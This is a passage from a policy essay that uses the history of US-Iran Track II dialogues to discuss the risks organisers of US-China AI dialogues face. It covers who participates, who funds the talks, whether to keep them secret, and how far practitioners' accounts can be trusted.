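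But participants who report to a government look more like its agents. Michael Spavor, a Canadian businessman whom China detained on the same day as Kovrig, later alleged that Kovrig had passed on to Canada what Spavor told him about North Korea. Kovrig said he had been open with Spavor. Canada reached a settlement with Spavor in 2024. An Iranian or Chinese participant has even more to fear if a counterpart sends a memo to an intelligence agency. The AI companies that met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023 seem to have chosen a middle course, in which the White House knew about the meetings but did not run them.

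Known hawks can protect a dialogue because voters and legislators do not expect them to defend it, but hawks are hard to recruit. The Iranians in the Stockholm group tried several times to recruit prominent conservatives and failed, apparently because conservative leaders would not take the political risk.

The Iranian government later solved the problem by choosing the participants itself. DiMaggio writes that after 2007 the Iranians who met Americans were mostly conservative officials and advisers, many of them veterans of the Iran-Iraq War. They represented the government better than the reformers had, but most had little experience with Americans, and fewer meetings took place. Inviting a hawkish former American official to an AI dialogue will similarly probably make the discussion less friendly and the result easier to defend in Congress.

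Organisers also protect themselves by leaving people out. The Iranians asked the Americans not to bring any Iranian-Americans to Stockholm. This removed an easy target for hardliners, but it also excluded many of the Americans who spoke Persian and knew the country. An AI dialogue that quietly stopped inviting scientists of Chinese descent would lose similar expertise, and it would further disadvantage people who already report more fear of investigation than their colleagues.

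Disclosing who pays is the easiest way for organisers to guard against suspicion at home. Crisis Group said that a European government and several European institutions had funded the Iran Experts Initiative, but it would not name them. This left readers to wonder whether Tehran had paid. A donor may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a name that reassures Americans can alarm the other side. One expert told Slim that the Rockefeller name added "legitimacy and gravitas" for Americans. It presumably helped less in Tehran, where officials were looking for signs of American subversion.

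Money can also damage a dialogue indirectly. John Allen, who led the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue when it began, resigned as president of Brookings in 2022 while the FBI was investigating whether he had secretly lobbied for Qatar, once a major Brookings donor. He denied it, and prosecutors closed the case without charging him. The dialogue survived, but critics of its work with China could have used the affair against it much more than they did.

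For exchanges on AI, the most important precaution may be to keep sensitive technical material off the agenda. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* assesses whether joint work in each research area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It finds that shared protocols and methods of verifying agreements may be suitable. American export controls generally do not cover published technology, so participants can discuss public papers and openly available models with much less legal risk.

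Avoiding discussion of unpublished failures makes a dialogue less useful to officials, who most need help with the details. Experts could draft the missing thresholds for the new US-China incident channel from published evaluations, but developers learn a great deal from failures they never publish. A definition drafted without discussing those failures may miss the worst cases.

The hardest choice for organisers is whether to keep the talks secret. DiMaggio considers discretion vital to the dialogues with Iran, and notes that participants usually agree in advance to tell the public nothing. Secrecy lets them say things that would end their careers at home. But it also keeps the public from hearing about successes, so organisers have little to show a hostile legislator. Secret exchanges can also come out years later, as the Zahrani emails did, and ordinary courtesies to a foreign official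 then look like a conspiracy.

In 2008 and 2009, three Americans from the Stockholm group, including the former ambassador Thomas Pickering, instead published articles on how to settle the nuclear dispute. They did so in their own names and on their own initiative, and the Iranians did not have to sign anything. Slim writes that any such decision raises the questions of when and where to publish and how much to disclose.

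Organisers of AI dialogues have published little about their precautions, but their choices differ visibly. The Brookings–Tsinghua group talks in private, and in 2024 the two institutions published a joint glossary of AI terms. The International Dialogues on AI Safety release statements with the signatories' names, and Sanders's panel was fully public. The Brookings approach looks the safest of these if organisers also disclose who attends and who pays. But naming participants gives a committee a list of people to investigate.

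### How far to trust the accounts

Most of the evidence comes from people who believe in dialogue, many of whom run dialogues themselves. Several other works on transfer have the same problem. Çuhadar and Dayton's *Oslo and Its Aftermath* reports what Israeli and Palestinian practitioners thought of their own efforts. Paffenholz's *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (2023) studies Yemen and Syria, and gives nearly twice as many pages to obstacles as to cases where transfer worked.

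| Source | What it covers | Who provides the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kaye | Middle Eastern and South Asian dialogues | A researcher at RAND |
| Slim | One dialogue, with 14 meetings and 11 interviews | An adviser to the foundation that funded it and took part |
| DiMaggio | American dialogues with Iran from 1997 to 2010 | The head of a think tank's Iran programme |
| Princeton University | 80 organisers and participants, interviewed in Europe and the Middle East | A visiting research group |
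| Cuhadar | Four Israeli-Palestinian initiatives | An academic |
| Jones | The field as a whole | An academic who runs an India-Pakistan dialogue |

Slim's review shows how easily the standard can be lowered. Slim counts the launch of the Stockholm dialogue and its survival for six years as "an achievement in itself", and says that the group influenced American policy far more than most Track II dialogues. Most of the people interviewed for the review were involved in the dialogue or sympathetic to it. Slim also admits that it is hard to connect any idea from the dialogue to a particular decision, and Jones calls evaluation a "particularly difficult area" across the field.

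Participants' accounts are more credible when they admit something embarrassing. Slim had no reason to invent the failed attempts to recruit conservatives, or the Iranian team's poor access to decision makers after 2005. Shultz's account is also useful because he says he disowned private initiatives while in office and valued them only after leaving. Many serving officials may share his earlier view. When the researcher Cynthia Chataway interviewed former American diplomats in the 1990s, many still saw Track II participants as "meddlers", although they thought dialogue could help before and after negotiations.

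A more serious problem is that these studies leave people out. Suppose 40 people join a dialogue, ten leave because of political pressure, and three of the 30 who stay have also come under pressure. A researcher who interviews only those who stayed will find that 10 per cent experienced pressure, when the true figure is 13 out of 40, or about a third. The study will also miss anyone who refused the first invitation.

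This bias hides evidence for the obstruction claim, probably most of all among participants from the rival state. An Iranian professor who lost a teaching post for meeting Americans would take another risk by telling an American researcher about it.
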